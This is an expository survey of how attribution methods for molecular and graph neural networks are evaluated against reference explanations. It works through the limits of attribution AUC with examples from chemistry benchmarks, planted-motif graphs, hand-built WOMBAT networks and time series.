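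Suppose the rule is "carbonyl and no phenyl" and a molecule contains both, plus eight other atoms. A method gives the two carbonyl atoms 0.4 and 0.3, the six phenyl atoms −0.2 and the other atoms 0. The AUC for the carbonyl atoms is 1, and so is the AUC for the phenyl atoms after the sign flip. If the method gives the phenyl atoms 0.2 instead, the first AUC is still 1, but after the sign flip the phenyl atoms outscore only the two carbonyl atoms. The second AUC drops to 0.2 and the average to 0.6. *Benchmarks for interpretation of QSAR models* credits McCloskey and colleagues with the first use of this measure in the field, and computes separate AUCs for atoms that raise and atoms that lower the prediction. Separate AUCs are more informative because an average of 0.6 could also come from two mediocre rankings.

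Under a rule like "no primary amine", binders don't contain the forbidden fragment, so they have no atoms to mark. All the information the AUC gives about such a rule therefore comes from the molecules that don't bind.

Some molecules satisfy a rule in more than one way. A molecule may contain two phenyl rings, or both fragments of an "or" rule, and finding any one of them is enough for the network to apply the rule. The team therefore computes an AUC for every possible selection of one or more of these fragments (seven selections if there are three copies of a fragment) and keeps the highest.

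A molecule with 20 atoms, two of them fluorine, shows why this is reasonable. Suppose the rule requires fluorine and the network uses only the first fluorine atom. A faithful method gives that atom a score of 1 and all others a score of 0. If the reference marks both fluorine atoms, the second one ties with all 18 unmarked atoms and the AUC is 0.75. If the reference marks only the first, the AUC is 1.0.

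But taking the maximum also raises the scores of bad methods, because it picks the labelling that best fits the scores. Random scores average 0.5 under any labelling fixed in advance. In the fluorine example, the best labelling always marks only the higher-scoring fluorine atom, so random scores average 0.68. With three fluorine atoms, they average 0.78. A method that reports only one of two fluorine atoms also gets a perfect AUC, even when the network uses both.

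### Accurate networks with low attribution AUCs

These are the results for nine of the 16 rules:

| Binding rule | Model AUC: graph convolution | Model AUC: message passing | Attribution AUC: graph convolution | Attribution AUC: message passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| No primary amine | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
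| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Unbranched alkane and carbonyl | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fluoride and alcohol and no alkene | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

For "primary amine and ether and phenyl", both networks classify almost perfectly, with model AUCs of 0.995 and 0.99, but the attribution AUCs are only 0.7 and 0.6. Taking the maximum over labelings can only have raised the attribution AUCs. McCloskey and colleagues considered two possible causes. Integrated Gradients may have misrepresented how the networks classify molecules, or the networks may have learned a different rule that gives the right answer for nearly all the test molecules.

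The reference may also be wrong for molecules that don't bind. The team scored those too, marking whichever required fragments they contained. For example, if a molecule has an amine and a phenyl but no ether, a network that follows the rule exactly will reject it with or without the amine. A method that scores atoms by the effect of removing them would then correctly give every atom 0, for an AUC of 0.5. Even with a perfect AUC on every binder, this method would average only 0.57 over the molecules that have at least one of the three fragments, since six out of seven of those don't bind. Integrated Gradients doesn't remove atoms, so it need not behave this way, and its good result for "fluoride and alcohol and no alkene" suggests that it often doesn't. Still, some of the shortfall may be due to the reference rather than the method or the network.

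### Editing molecules to find the cause

To choose between their two explanations, McCloskey and colleagues looked at molecules that the network had classified correctly but that had high scores on atoms outside the rule's fragments. They edited those atoms while keeping the rule satisfied. A network that had learned the rule would have made the same prediction after the edits.

One molecule had a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl, and the network predicted a 0.97 probability of binding. Several atoms in other rings had misplaced scores. The team changed those atoms and inserted a carbon atom between them and the amine, and the prediction fell to 0.20. Another molecule, which satisfied the last rule in the table, also had a predicted probability of 0.97. The misplaced score was on the carbon atom of a carbonyl, and when the team changed the carbonyl's double bond to a single bond, the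 prediction fell to 0.018. The team found at least one such edit for every rule without a high attribution AUC, and concluded that the networks had not learned those rules.

That conclusion about the networks is sound, because a single molecule that satisfies the rule but gets a prediction of 0.20 proves that the network computes something else. It doesn't prove that each misplaced score was right. The first edit changed the ring atoms and moved the amine away from them, and either change could have lowered the prediction. The second edit is harder to interpret, because changing a carbonyl's double bond to a single bond normally produces an alcohol, and the rule allows an alcohol only if there is also a primary amine. The network may have reacted to the new alcohol without having relied on the carbonyl. Even when a network departs from the rule, the attribution method can misrepresent how.

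It would help to know how often editing atoms without misplaced scores changes the prediction. The revised version of the study, *Using Attribution to Decode Binding Mechanism in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2019), reports a similar test. The team added or removed an atom or a bond in the test molecules in nearly every chemically valid way, then edited the resulting molecules in the same way, which made the test set about 5,000 times larger. For "primary amine and ether and phenyl", the graph convolution network had a model AUC of 0.992 on the edited molecules, against 0.995 on the originals. Most edits therefore do little harm to the network's predictions, yet the team found harmful ones after trying a few by hand. This is evidence that the misplaced scores contained information about the network.

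The attribution AUC is a much weaker guide to how far a network departs from the rule. For "fluoride and carbonyl", the message-passing network had an attribution AUC of only 0.61 but a model AUC of 0.999 on the edited molecules. For "no primary amine", its attribution AUC was 1.0, but its model AUC on those molecules fell to 0.944. Across all 16 rules, the rank correlation between the attribution AUC and the model AUC on edited molecules is 0.51 for graph convolution and 0.36 for message passing.

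McCloskey and colleagues treat a low attribution AUC as a warning about the network and its training data. They assume that Integrated Gradients is faithful, and they state that the AUC does not measure whether attributions are correct. A chemist who suspects that certain fragments cause binding can relabel the available molecules according to that hypothesis, train a network on the new labels, and check whether the attributions recover the fragments.

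The researchers tried this with molecules tested against a real protein, ADRB2. They used the hypothesis that binding requires a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a charged amine to label 934 molecules as binders and 14,290 as non-binders. The network had a model AUC of 1.0 but an attribution AUC of 0.11, and its attributions consistently highlighted only the charged amine. When the researchers edited a binder so that it no longer satisfied the rule, the prediction fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

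The network had clearly not learned the rule, but that alone does not explain an AUC as low as 0.11. Suppose the network used only the nitrogen atom, one of the nine atoms the rule marks, and a faithful method gave every other atom a score of 0. The other eight marked atoms would then tie with the unmarked atoms, and the AUC for a binder would be 0.56. For the AUC to be 0.11, most of the marked atoms must score below the rest of the molecule.

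### How an accurate model learns another rule

Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, found that simpler models can also make accurate predictions with poor attributions. These models receive a molecule as a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries that record which small fragments it contains. The study used four rules, each requiring three fragments, with 600 binders and 600 non-binders per rule.

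For each prediction, Sundar and Colwell looked for a set of entries that alone kept the model's output almost unchanged. An atom's score was the number of fragments in that set that contained it. They used cosine similarity instead of AUC to compare the scores with the rule, and normalized the result by what the same kind of model achieved after training on random labels. Many of the models predicted the labels with very high AUCs, but their attribution scores were much lower and varied widely from molecule to molecule.

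The study traced the errors to the data. One rule required a benzene ring, an alkyne and a hydroxyl group, but benzene was not among the 20 features most correlated with binding, presumably because so many non-binders also contain it. A model could therefore predict binding well while giving benzene little weight. When Sundar and Colwell added non-binders that had some of the required fragments but not all, the attributions missed fewer relevant atoms. McCloskey and colleagues' balanced sampling includes such molecules from the start.

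The attributions also highlighted ethers, which were not part of the rule. Balanced sampling does not solve this problem. In Zinc12, ethers often occur with benzene rings and alkynes, so they correlated with binding. After Sundar and Colwell corrected for how often fragments co-occur in the whole database, the strongest correlations were between the three fragments in the rule.

They also argue that if two accurate models give different attributions for a molecule that both classify correctly, at least one attribution must be wrong. This is true if "wrong" means that the attribution misses the real cause of binding, but both attributions may still be faithful to their own models.

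Conversely, attributions can agree well with a reference even when the model predicts only moderately well. In *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns*, Poelking, Chessari and colleagues (2022) trained models on experimental data for dozens of proteins. The average model AUC was only about 0.75, yet the attributions agreed well with annotations that expert modellers had made beforehand. They criticize earlier work for relying on synthetic references, though their own reference has the weakness of any human reference.

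### Ranking attribution methods

*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) used the attribution AUC to rank attribution methods, which McCloskey and colleagues had avoided doing. McCloskey was also an author of the 2020 paper. Four of its tasks used the earlier data, with the rules "benzene", "fluoride and carbonyl", "unbranched alkane and carbonyl" and "amine and ether and benzene".

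The comparison covered four network designs and included Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, two versions of GradCAM, and class activation mapping (CAM). CAM requires a network that ends by adding up its descriptions of all the atoms and turning the sum into a prediction. Each atom's score is its share of that sum. An atom's description also contains information about its neighbours, so CAM may give the atom credit that belongs to a neighbour.

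For every combination of network design, method and task, the team trained networks in 195 configurations. It kept the 10% with the best test accuracy and averaged their attribution AUCs, taking the maximum where several labelings were valid. Because this maximum also raises the AUC of random guesses, the team included random scores as a control, which is a better baseline than 0.5. CAM and Integrated Gradients scored highest, and 90% of the pairwise comparisons between methods were statistically significant. Graph convolution networks had the highest average among the network designs, but only 31.7% of the comparisons between designs were significant. The team recommends CAM with a graph convolution network, and Integrated Gradients where CAM does not apply.

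One way to deal with imperfect models was to keep only the best networks. The selected networks all had a predictive performance above 95%, but this does not show that they had learned the rules. For "amine and ether and benzene", only one molecule in eight binds, so a network could reach 95% accuracy while rejecting 40% of the binders. The networks of McCloskey and colleagues had departed from the same rules even with model AUCs of 0.99 and above.

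Other results confirm that the attribution AUC depends on more than the method and the accuracy of the network. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues saw the AUC decline late in training even when the network was not overfitting. *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) reran three of the tasks, with 80 trials per combination, and found that penalties added during training can raise the attribution AUC. The attribution methods were the same, so the improvement came from the networks.

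The team's second approach was to make the networks worse on purpose, since a faithful method's attribution AUC should then fall. They shuffled the labels of a growing share of the training molecules and measured the rank correlation between the networks' performance and their attribution AUC. CAM had the highest correlation overall. This test doesn't need a perfect network, but it checks only whether AUC and performance fall together, so a method could pass while consistently highlighting the wrong atoms alongside the right ones.

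In another version of the test, the correct label depended on a fragment P, but a second fragment Q accompanied P in more and more of the training molecules. The team expected a faithful method to highlight both fragments more clearly as they occurred together more often, and CAM and Integrated Gradients generally did. However, if P and Q always occur together, a network can classify every training molecule by Q alone. For such a network, a faithful method would highlight only Q, and if the fragments were of equal size, its AUC against a reference that marks both would be 0.75.

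Reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, raised two further doubts. One questioned whether splitting a bond's score equally between its atoms reflects what each atom contributes. Others doubted that a ranking based on molecules would hold in other fields.

### Checking the network first

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, did more to check the network before grading the methods. Their benchmark has 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, such as detecting boron atoms, detecting indole (two fused rings) and counting rings. For five of the tasks, they replaced the marked atoms with carbon and tested whether the network still found the pattern. The network's F1 score against the original labels fell from 99.8% to 0 for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole.

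The boron result is good evidence that the network's prediction depends on the marked atom. The indole result is weaker because the replacement changes only the one nitrogen atom in indole's rings. It can't show whether the network uses the rings' eight carbon atoms, which the reference also marks.

Proszewska and colleagues also computed the scores using only correct predictions. With one exception, the scores changed by at most 0.06. Classification errors were therefore not a major cause of low scores, though the models may still have relied on shortcuts.

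Across the tasks, Integrated Gradients had an average AUC of 0.85 on molecules that contained the pattern, compared with 0.76 for PGMExplainer, a method designed for graph networks. On molecules without the pattern, where no atom should stand out, PGMExplainer passed the benchmark's check 98% of the time on average, compared with 39% for Integrated Gradients. A user choosing by AUC alone would therefore pick Integrated Gradients, even though it more often highlights atoms in molecules without the pattern.

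Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot fully guarantee that a trained network relies only on the marked atoms. Matuszek and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the network's weights by hand.

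## Graphs with a planted pattern, and networks built by hand to detect it

The atoms and bonds of a molecule form a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Graph networks can also process other graphs, including randomly generated ones. Random graphs are convenient for testing attribution methods because a researcher can attach a small pattern to each one, train a network to recognize the pattern, and use the pattern as the reference.

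### Looking for a house

The 2019 paper that introduced GNNExplainer, the first attribution method made specifically for graph networks, also introduced this kind of benchmark. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes how it works and how later papers adopted it. The best-known pattern is a "house" of five nodes and six edges, a square with a triangle on top. Depending on the dataset, the network either predicts the role of a single node, such as its position in a house, or classifies a whole graph. In BA-2Motifs, for example, the network predicts whether each graph contains a house or a ring of five nodes.

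An attribution method then scores the nodes, or sometimes the edges (Tortorella, 2025). A BA-2Motifs graph has 25 nodes, of which five are relevant and 20 are irrelevant.

### How a faithful method can lose

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that such comparisons are often an unfair test of attribution methods. Chaszczewicz summarizes the problems they found, and small examples show how each one affects the AUC.

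A network trained to distinguish houses from rings can detect only houses and output "ring" when it finds none. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built graph networks from decision trees so that people could read their rules, and found this rule on BA-2Motifs. When the graph contains a ring, such a network relies on none of the ring's nodes, so a faithful method gives all 25 nodes the same score and gets an AUC of 0.5 on that graph. If the method gets 1.0 on the houses and the two classes are equally common, its average AUC is 0.75. A method that wrongly highlights the rings as well averages 1.0.

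A network may also need only part of a pattern to predict the label. The square or the triangle alone predicts it almost as well as the whole house. In BA-2Motifs the triangle is fully sufficient, because neither the rings nor the random parts of the graphs contain one. If a network uses only the triangle, a faithful method scores its three nodes 1 and all others 0. The other two nodes of the house then tie with the 20 irrelevant nodes, so the AUC is 0.8. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a comparison of many methods, warns that several popular benchmarks have this flaw.

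A reference can also be too easy to match. Suppose the network predicts the role of the node at the top of the roof, and the house is attached to the random graph by one of its bottom corners. The house's other four nodes are one or two steps from the top, while every node outside the house is at least three steps away. Ranking nodes by their closeness to the top therefore gives an AUC of 1.0 without using the network. Personalized PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk from the starting node visits them, can do well for the same reason. According to Chaszczewicz, *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that simple rankings like these almost always beat the specialized attribution methods on the original datasets.

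Finally, the network may be too weak to have learned the pattern, or its design may force it to process other parts of the graph. High accuracy doesn't rule this out. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examined a network that classified planted patterns with an accuracy of 0.9964. The network was also very likely to assign eight other patterns to the class defined by a variant of the house, so it had learned a looser rule than the one used to label the graphs.

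An attribution method can also get a high AUC by highlighting the planted pattern even when the network relies on something else. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao (2023) trained a network on data in which each pattern tended to appear with a particular type of random graph, so the network could learn to use the surroundings instead of the pattern. PGExplainer, which trains a small second network to score edges, still highlighted the patterns, much as it had for a network trained on clean data. Nobody knows exactly how much the biased network relied on the surroundings, but a user can't detect the bias from an explanation that hardly changes.

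### Better generators, same networks

Faber and colleagues proposed three replacement benchmarks. Gradient-based methods had mixed results on them, GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did poorly, and no method did well on all three.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, presented ShapeGGen, a program that generates graphs with planted patterns. A researcher can choose the size of the pattern, how similar neighbouring nodes are, and how many node features are informative. The design is meant to prevent redundant patterns, weak networks and reference explanations that a trivial ranking can recover. The team included random explanations for comparison, and when a graph had several valid references, it scored each explanation against the best match.

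The main accuracy score was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of nodes in both the explanation and the reference by the number in either. The team took the top 25% of nodes as the explanation. This fixed cutoff can lower the score of a perfect ranking. If a node's surroundings contain 40 nodes and the pattern has five, the explanation contains ten, so the Jaccard index cannot exceed 0.5 even when the AUC is 1.

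SubgraphX, which searches for an influential connected piece of the graph, was the most accurate method on average, but no method did well on every measure. Explanations were much less faithful when the pattern was a house than when it was a triangle. Chaszczewicz reports that gradient-based methods did better than SubgraphX on three datasets of real molecules, so success on generated graphs does not reliably show which method to use elsewhere.

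ShapeGGen controls the data, but not the rules that networks learn from it. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of network on BA-2Motifs and three similar datasets, and the best network of each kind classified every training and test graph correctly. But in three of the four datasets, counting edges also separates the classes perfectly. A BA-2Motifs graph has 26 edges if it contains a house and 25 if it contains a ring, so its nodes have an average of 2.08 or 2 neighbours.

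The researchers wrote a second reference for this rule, which marks all nodes with more than three neighbours because they raise the average. They then computed the AUC of the same attributions against both references. These are the results for BA-2Motifs:

| Network | Integrated Gradients: planted pattern | Integrated Gradients: well-connected nodes | CAM: planted pattern | CAM: well-connected nodes |
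|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph echo state network | 0.776 | 1.0 | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| Graph isomorphism network | 1.0 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| Graph convolution network | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

The echo state network, most of whose weights stay at their random starting values, almost certainly counts edges. Both attribution methods would look mediocre on this network if they were judged only by the planted pattern, although they seem to have described the network correctly.

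Their AUC of almost 0.8 against the pattern is also misleadingly high. In a graph with three hubs, five house nodes and 17 nodes at the ends of branches, a method that ranks nodes by their number of neighbours would place the house nodes below the hubs and above the other 17. Its AUC against the house would be 17/20, or 0.85, even though neither the network nor the method had identified the house.

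Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the other two networks generally learned the intended patterns, but the evidence for this is weaker. On BA-2Motifs, the attributions for the graph convolution network match the well-connected nodes better than they match the pattern. In another dataset, where the pattern is a three-by-three grid, the two attribution methods disagree about the graph isomorphism network. Integrated Gradients has an AUC of 0.863 against the pattern and 1.0 against the well-connected nodes, while CAM has AUCs of 0.954 and 0.822. The researchers suspect that gradients are misleading here because the node features carry no information. They may be right, but these AUCs can't be used to check, because the researchers inferred the networks' rules from the attributions.

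### Setting the weights by hand

WOMBAT, the benchmark by Matuszek and colleagues, removes this circularity by not training the networks. Its 14 graph networks each detect one pattern of atoms in real molecules. The researchers chose the patterns from a published list of 4,860 fragments common in biologically active compounds. They left out the roughly two-thirds that contain rings, because standard graph networks cannot reliably detect specific rings.

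In each layer of the network, every atom receives a message from each of its neighbours. The message from atom i to atom j is

mᵢⱼ = ReLU(xᵢ W_from) × ReLU(xⱼ W_to) × ReLU(eᵢⱼ W_bond),

where xᵢ and xⱼ describe the two atoms, eᵢⱼ describes the bond between them, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The three W's are the weights that the researchers set. Because the equation multiplies three factors, the message is zero unless the sender, the receiver and the bond are all of the right kind. Each atom then adds up its messages, adds a fixed number b, and applies ReLU again:

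zⱼ = ReLU(b + Σᵢ mᵢⱼ).

Suppose the network must detect whether a nitrogen atom has single bonds to at least four carbon atoms. The weights let through only messages from carbon to nitrogen along single bonds, each with a value of 1, and b is −3. Four such carbon atoms give 4 − 3 = 1, while three give 0. Later layers combine results like this one to detect larger fragments. The network for the largest pattern needs seven layers.

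After the last layer, an atom completes the pattern if all of its d numbers are positive. Multiplying them (after applying ReLU) gives a value pᵢ that is positive for such an atom and 0 for any other. The last step, called the readout, turns these values into one prediction for the molecule. Matuszek and colleagues tried two versions:

r₁ = maxᵢ pᵢ

r₂ = ReLU(1 − Πᵢ ReLU(1 − pᵢ))

We can call r₁ the maximum readout and r₂ the bounded readout. Both give 0 if no atom completes the pattern. If at least one does, r₁ is the largest of the pᵢ and can exceed 1. In r₂, any pᵢ of 1 or more makes the product 0, so the prediction is exactly 1.

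### Checking the rule on millions of molecules

The researchers tested each network on molecules from PubChem, a public database. They used up to 5 million molecules with the network's pattern, up to 5 million random ones without it, and up to 5 million "hard" ones that lack the pattern but share at least half of its small structural features. Every network classified all of its test molecules correctly, including more than 5 million without its pattern.

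There is less evidence for molecules that do contain the pattern, because PubChem yielded only 24 for Pattern 3 and 34 for Pattern 5. A network that missed one in ten such molecules would still classify all 24 correctly about 8% of the time. However, the case for these networks also rests on their weights, from which anyone can read the rule. Matuszek and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally proved the networks correct.

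Many of the patterns contain wildcards, which stand for any atom other than hydrogen. The original definitions require different wildcards to match different atoms, but message passing can't generally enforce this, so the researchers also relaxed that rule. For Pattern 2, the original and relaxed versions give different results on 74% of a sample of molecules, either about whether the pattern is present or about which atoms belong to it. For most patterns, the two versions almost always give the same result. Relaxing the rule doesn't affect the comparison of attribution methods, since the reference uses the relaxed version too, but it means the Pattern 2 network detects a looser pattern than the published fragment.

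### Which methods found the pattern

The comparison used up to 10,000 molecules with each pattern and 10,000 without it, but no more than 100 of each for the slowest methods. Besides the methods already described, it included Input × Gradient, which multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature, and Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the features. "Perfect" in the table means that the AUC was 1 on every tested molecule that contained the pattern:

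| Method | Mean AUC: maximum readout | Mean AUC: bounded readout | Mean average precision: maximum | Mean average precision: bounded | Perfect patterns: maximum | Perfect patterns: bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.999 | 3 | 2, 3, 6–14 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 12, 14 | 12, 14 |
| Gradients | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.963 | 0.343 | 3 | none |
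| Input × Gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.343 | 3 | none |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.812 | none | none |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.402 | 0.404 | none | 12 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.404 | none | none |

A method that gives all atoms the same score gets an average precision equal to the share of relevant atoms, which averages 0.343 over the patterns. This share also affects the average precision of SubgraphX. With the maximum readout, SubgraphX has nearly the same AUC on Pattern 3 (0.916) as on Pattern 13 (0.905), but its average precision is 0.929 on Pattern 3 and 0.720 on Pattern 13. Pattern 3 covers 68% of the atoms in its molecules and Pattern 13 only 14%, so a few false alarms lower precision far more on Pattern 13.

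A mean AUC close to 1 can hide frequent errors. Shapley value sampling has a mean AUC of 0.964 on Pattern 3 with the bounded readout, but it ranks the atoms perfectly in only three of 22 molecules. Its results improve with more samples. For Pattern 1, the mean AUC of Integrated Gradients rounds to 1.000, although its ranking is imperfect in 39 of 7,660 molecules.

To check that no atom stands out in molecules without the pattern, the researchers computed the interquartile range, the distance between the first and third quartiles of the atoms' scores. A method fails if any score lies more than 1.5 times this distance below the first quartile or above the third. If seven atoms score 0 and one scores 0.1, both quartiles are 0, so the atom scoring 0.1 is an outlier and the method fails.

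All the methods passed this test on every molecule except PGExplainer, which failed on one out of 140,000. The researchers left out SubgraphX, which always selects some atoms. Passing is weak evidence that a method works, because a method that gives every atom a score of 0 always passes. PGExplainer had an AUC of 0.5 on 13 of the 14 patterns, so it found nothing in the molecules that did contain the pattern either.

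### Changing only the readout

Switching from the maximum to the bounded readout changes no classifications but lowers the mean AUC of plain gradients from 0.972 to 0.500. When a real molecule contains the pattern, slightly changing any feature leaves the bounded readout's prediction at 1, so all gradients are zero and every atom gets the same score. Integrated Gradients avoids this because it also adds up gradients along the path from the blank molecule to the real one, where the prediction rises from 0 to 1.

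When a molecule contains several copies of the pattern, the maximum readout passes the gradient only to the copy with the largest value. With two separate copies of equal size, this lowers the AUC to 0.75, as in the example of the molecule with two fluorine atoms. This is the main reason Integrated Gradients does worse with the maximum readout than with the bounded one.

The attribution method may not be at fault here. The reference marks every copy, but the network would give the same classification if either copy were missing. McCloskey and colleagues, who accept any one copy as a correct answer, would have given the same attributions an AUC of 1. Knowing a network's weights therefore isn't enough to determine which atoms are relevant when a molecule contains more evidence than the network needs. Matuszek and colleagues concede that with several copies, a smaller explanation than theirs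 could pass the usual tests, though they consider such an explanation unintuitive.

### A partly present carbon atom

With the bounded readout, Integrated Gradients makes most of its errors on Pattern 4, where its ranking is imperfect in 173 of 1,137 molecules. Matuszek and colleagues could trace the cause step by step because they knew what every weight was for.

Pattern 4 includes a nitrogen atom attached to short carbon chains. This nitrogen may have three or four carbon neighbours, and the network has a separate circuit for each case. In one of the problem molecules, the nitrogen has four, one of which is not part of the pattern. If we remove that carbon atom, the three-carbon circuit detects the pattern instead and the prediction stays at 1. A faithful method should therefore rank that atom below the atoms of the pattern.

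But Integrated Gradients scales all features up together from 0 to 1. When they are at a fraction α of their real values, each message is α³, and the test for four carbon neighbours gives ReLU(4α³ − 3). This is 0 until α reaches about 0.91 and is only 0.65 at α = 0.97. In this range, slightly increasing the extra carbon atom's feature strengthens the four-carbon circuit, and the effect passes through the later layers to the prediction. Integrated Gradients adds up these positive gradients and ranks the extra carbon above two atoms of the pattern.

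The computation is correct by the definition of Integrated Gradients, but the score partly reflects how the network treats inputs that can't exist, such as a molecule containing 97% of a carbon atom. Earlier research had shown that the integration path can distort attributions (Guided IG is one attempt to fix this), but here the researchers could follow the distortion through each layer.

### The same rule in a different network

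Several networks can implement the same rule, so the researchers tested how much an attribution AUC depends on the implementation. Pattern 12 consists of a carbon atom with one hydrogen atom, a double-bonded oxygen atom, and one other neighbour. The original network needs one layer. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly on all 9,999 molecules.

A second version has six layers, most of which only pass signals through neighbouring atoms. It makes the same predictions, but passing signals this way lets irrelevant atoms contribute gradients along the path. The mean AUC of Integrated Gradients falls only to 0.97, but the share of perfect rankings falls to 7.6%.

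PGExplainer's results also depend on how the network is built. The method scores each edge from the network's final descriptions of the two atoms it joins, and in the WOMBAT networks most of these descriptions are all zeros. PGExplainer cannot distinguish a relevant edge from an irrelevant one if both join two such atoms. On a version of the Pattern 12 network that leaves a clear signal at the central carbon atom, PGExplainer always had an AUC of 1. When an extra layer moved this signal to the neighbouring atoms, the AUC was 1 for only 5% of the molecules.

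Some of the poor results may also be due to training or tuning. For Pattern 14, PGExplainer succeeded in only one of seven runs with the best settings the researchers found. Poor tuning is less likely to explain GNNExplainer's failure, since none of 50,000 settings produced a correct attribution for any molecule with that pattern.

The researchers also built a network from a more conventional type of layer to detect molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbonyl group. It made no errors on about a million molecules, yet the attributions were far worse than before. Gradients had the highest mean AUC, at 0.788, followed by Integrated Gradients at 0.708. Only gradients produced any perfect rankings, for three of 9,999 molecules.

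Most methods gave credit to the fluorine atom and the carbonyl carbon but not to the carbonyl oxygen or the atom next to the fluorine. When two of the four relevant atoms are tied with the irrelevant ones, the AUC is 0.75, close to what the researchers measured. Integrated Gradients gives the oxygen atom no credit because this network encodes oxygen as a list of zeros, the same as a blank atom.

This result makes it harder to treat a low attribution AUC as a warning about the network, as McCloskey and colleagues did. The network here follows its rule, yet its AUC falls between those of their two trained networks on a similar task. The references and encodings differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Integrated Gradients can clearly give a low AUC when nothing is wrong with the network.

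The check for molecules without the pattern is also harder to interpret for this network. Integrated Gradients passed it on only 15% of these molecules. Many of them contain one of the two required fragments, which raises the network's output, but not enough for a positive prediction. A faithful method should highlight that fragment and therefore fail the check.

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank attribution methods. The hand-built networks prove that a type of failure can happen and show what causes it, but not how often it happens in trained networks. A method designed for the smooth, redundant computations of a trained network may do badly on a logical circuit and well in practice, or the reverse.

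### From a perfect ranking to a usable threshold

A method can have an AUC of 1 even if its scores make the full pattern hard to identify and misrepresent how much each atom matters. Suppose a molecule has six atoms, three of which form the pattern, and a method gives the pattern atoms 0.90, 0.04 and 0.03 and the others 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The AUC is 1 because every pattern atom scores higher than every other atom, but a chemist who highlights atoms with at least half the maximum score would highlight only one. Judging by the scores, this atom also matters more than 20 times as much as the next one, although the network needs all three equally and would reject the molecule if any were missing.

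In the example, any threshold above 0.02 and up to 0.03 selects exactly the pattern. Matuszek and colleagues prove that, for their networks with the bounded readout, keeping only the atoms selected by such a threshold leaves the prediction at 1, and removing them lowers it to 0.

For these networks, a user could sometimes find the threshold without the reference. Blanking an atom in a WOMBAT network has the same effect as removing it, so the user could restore the atoms in order of score, as for an insertion curve, and stop when the prediction becomes 1. In the example, this happens after the third atom, which completes the pattern. If the molecule contained a second copy of the pattern, the user might stop before restoring it.

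A trained network has no such clear stopping point, because its output may rise gradually as the user adds the atoms back. The user would have to decide how much of the original output is enough, and different thresholds would lead to different explanations from the same perfect ranking.

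## Time series in which few points are relevant

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the readings of a heart monitor. A model may classify a long recording by a short stretch of it, so the relevant features can be a much smaller share of the input than a chemical fragment is of a molecule or a house-shaped motif is of a graph. Attribution AUC doesn't reflect how small this share is, so a poor ranking can still get a high AUC.

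### A high AUC with nothing relevant at the top

Suppose a recording has 10,000 points, and the reference marks 100 of them as relevant. An attribution method ranks 300 irrelevant points first, then the 100 relevant ones, then everything else. Each relevant point outscores 9,600 of the 9,900 irrelevant points, so the AUC is 9,600/9,900, or 0.970. Yet a doctor who looked at the 300 highest-scoring points would see no relevant ones.

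The AUC stays high because FPR is the number of false alarms divided by the number of irrelevant points, which is large. When the threshold reaches the first relevant point, 300 false alarms have occurred, but FPR is only 300/9,900, or 3%. TPR then rises from 0 to 1 while FPR stays at 3%, and TPR remains at 1 over the other 97% of the horizontal axis.

Precision is the share of selected points that are relevant, so the thousands of points that the method correctly ranked low don't enter into it. Average precision takes the precision at the rank of each relevant point and averages these values. The k-th relevant point has rank 300 + k, which gives

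average precision = (1/100) × Σₖ k / (300 + k) ≈ 0.14.

The terms range from 1/301 for the first relevant point to 100/400 for the last. A random ranking would score about 0.01, so the method is well above chance, but far worse than a reader would expect from 0.970.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend precision for this reason. In their example, a classifier finds 60% of the positives and raises false alarms on 40% of the negatives. With ten positives and ten negatives, its precision is 0.6. With five positives and fifteen negatives, precision falls to 0.33, although TPR and FPR are the same.

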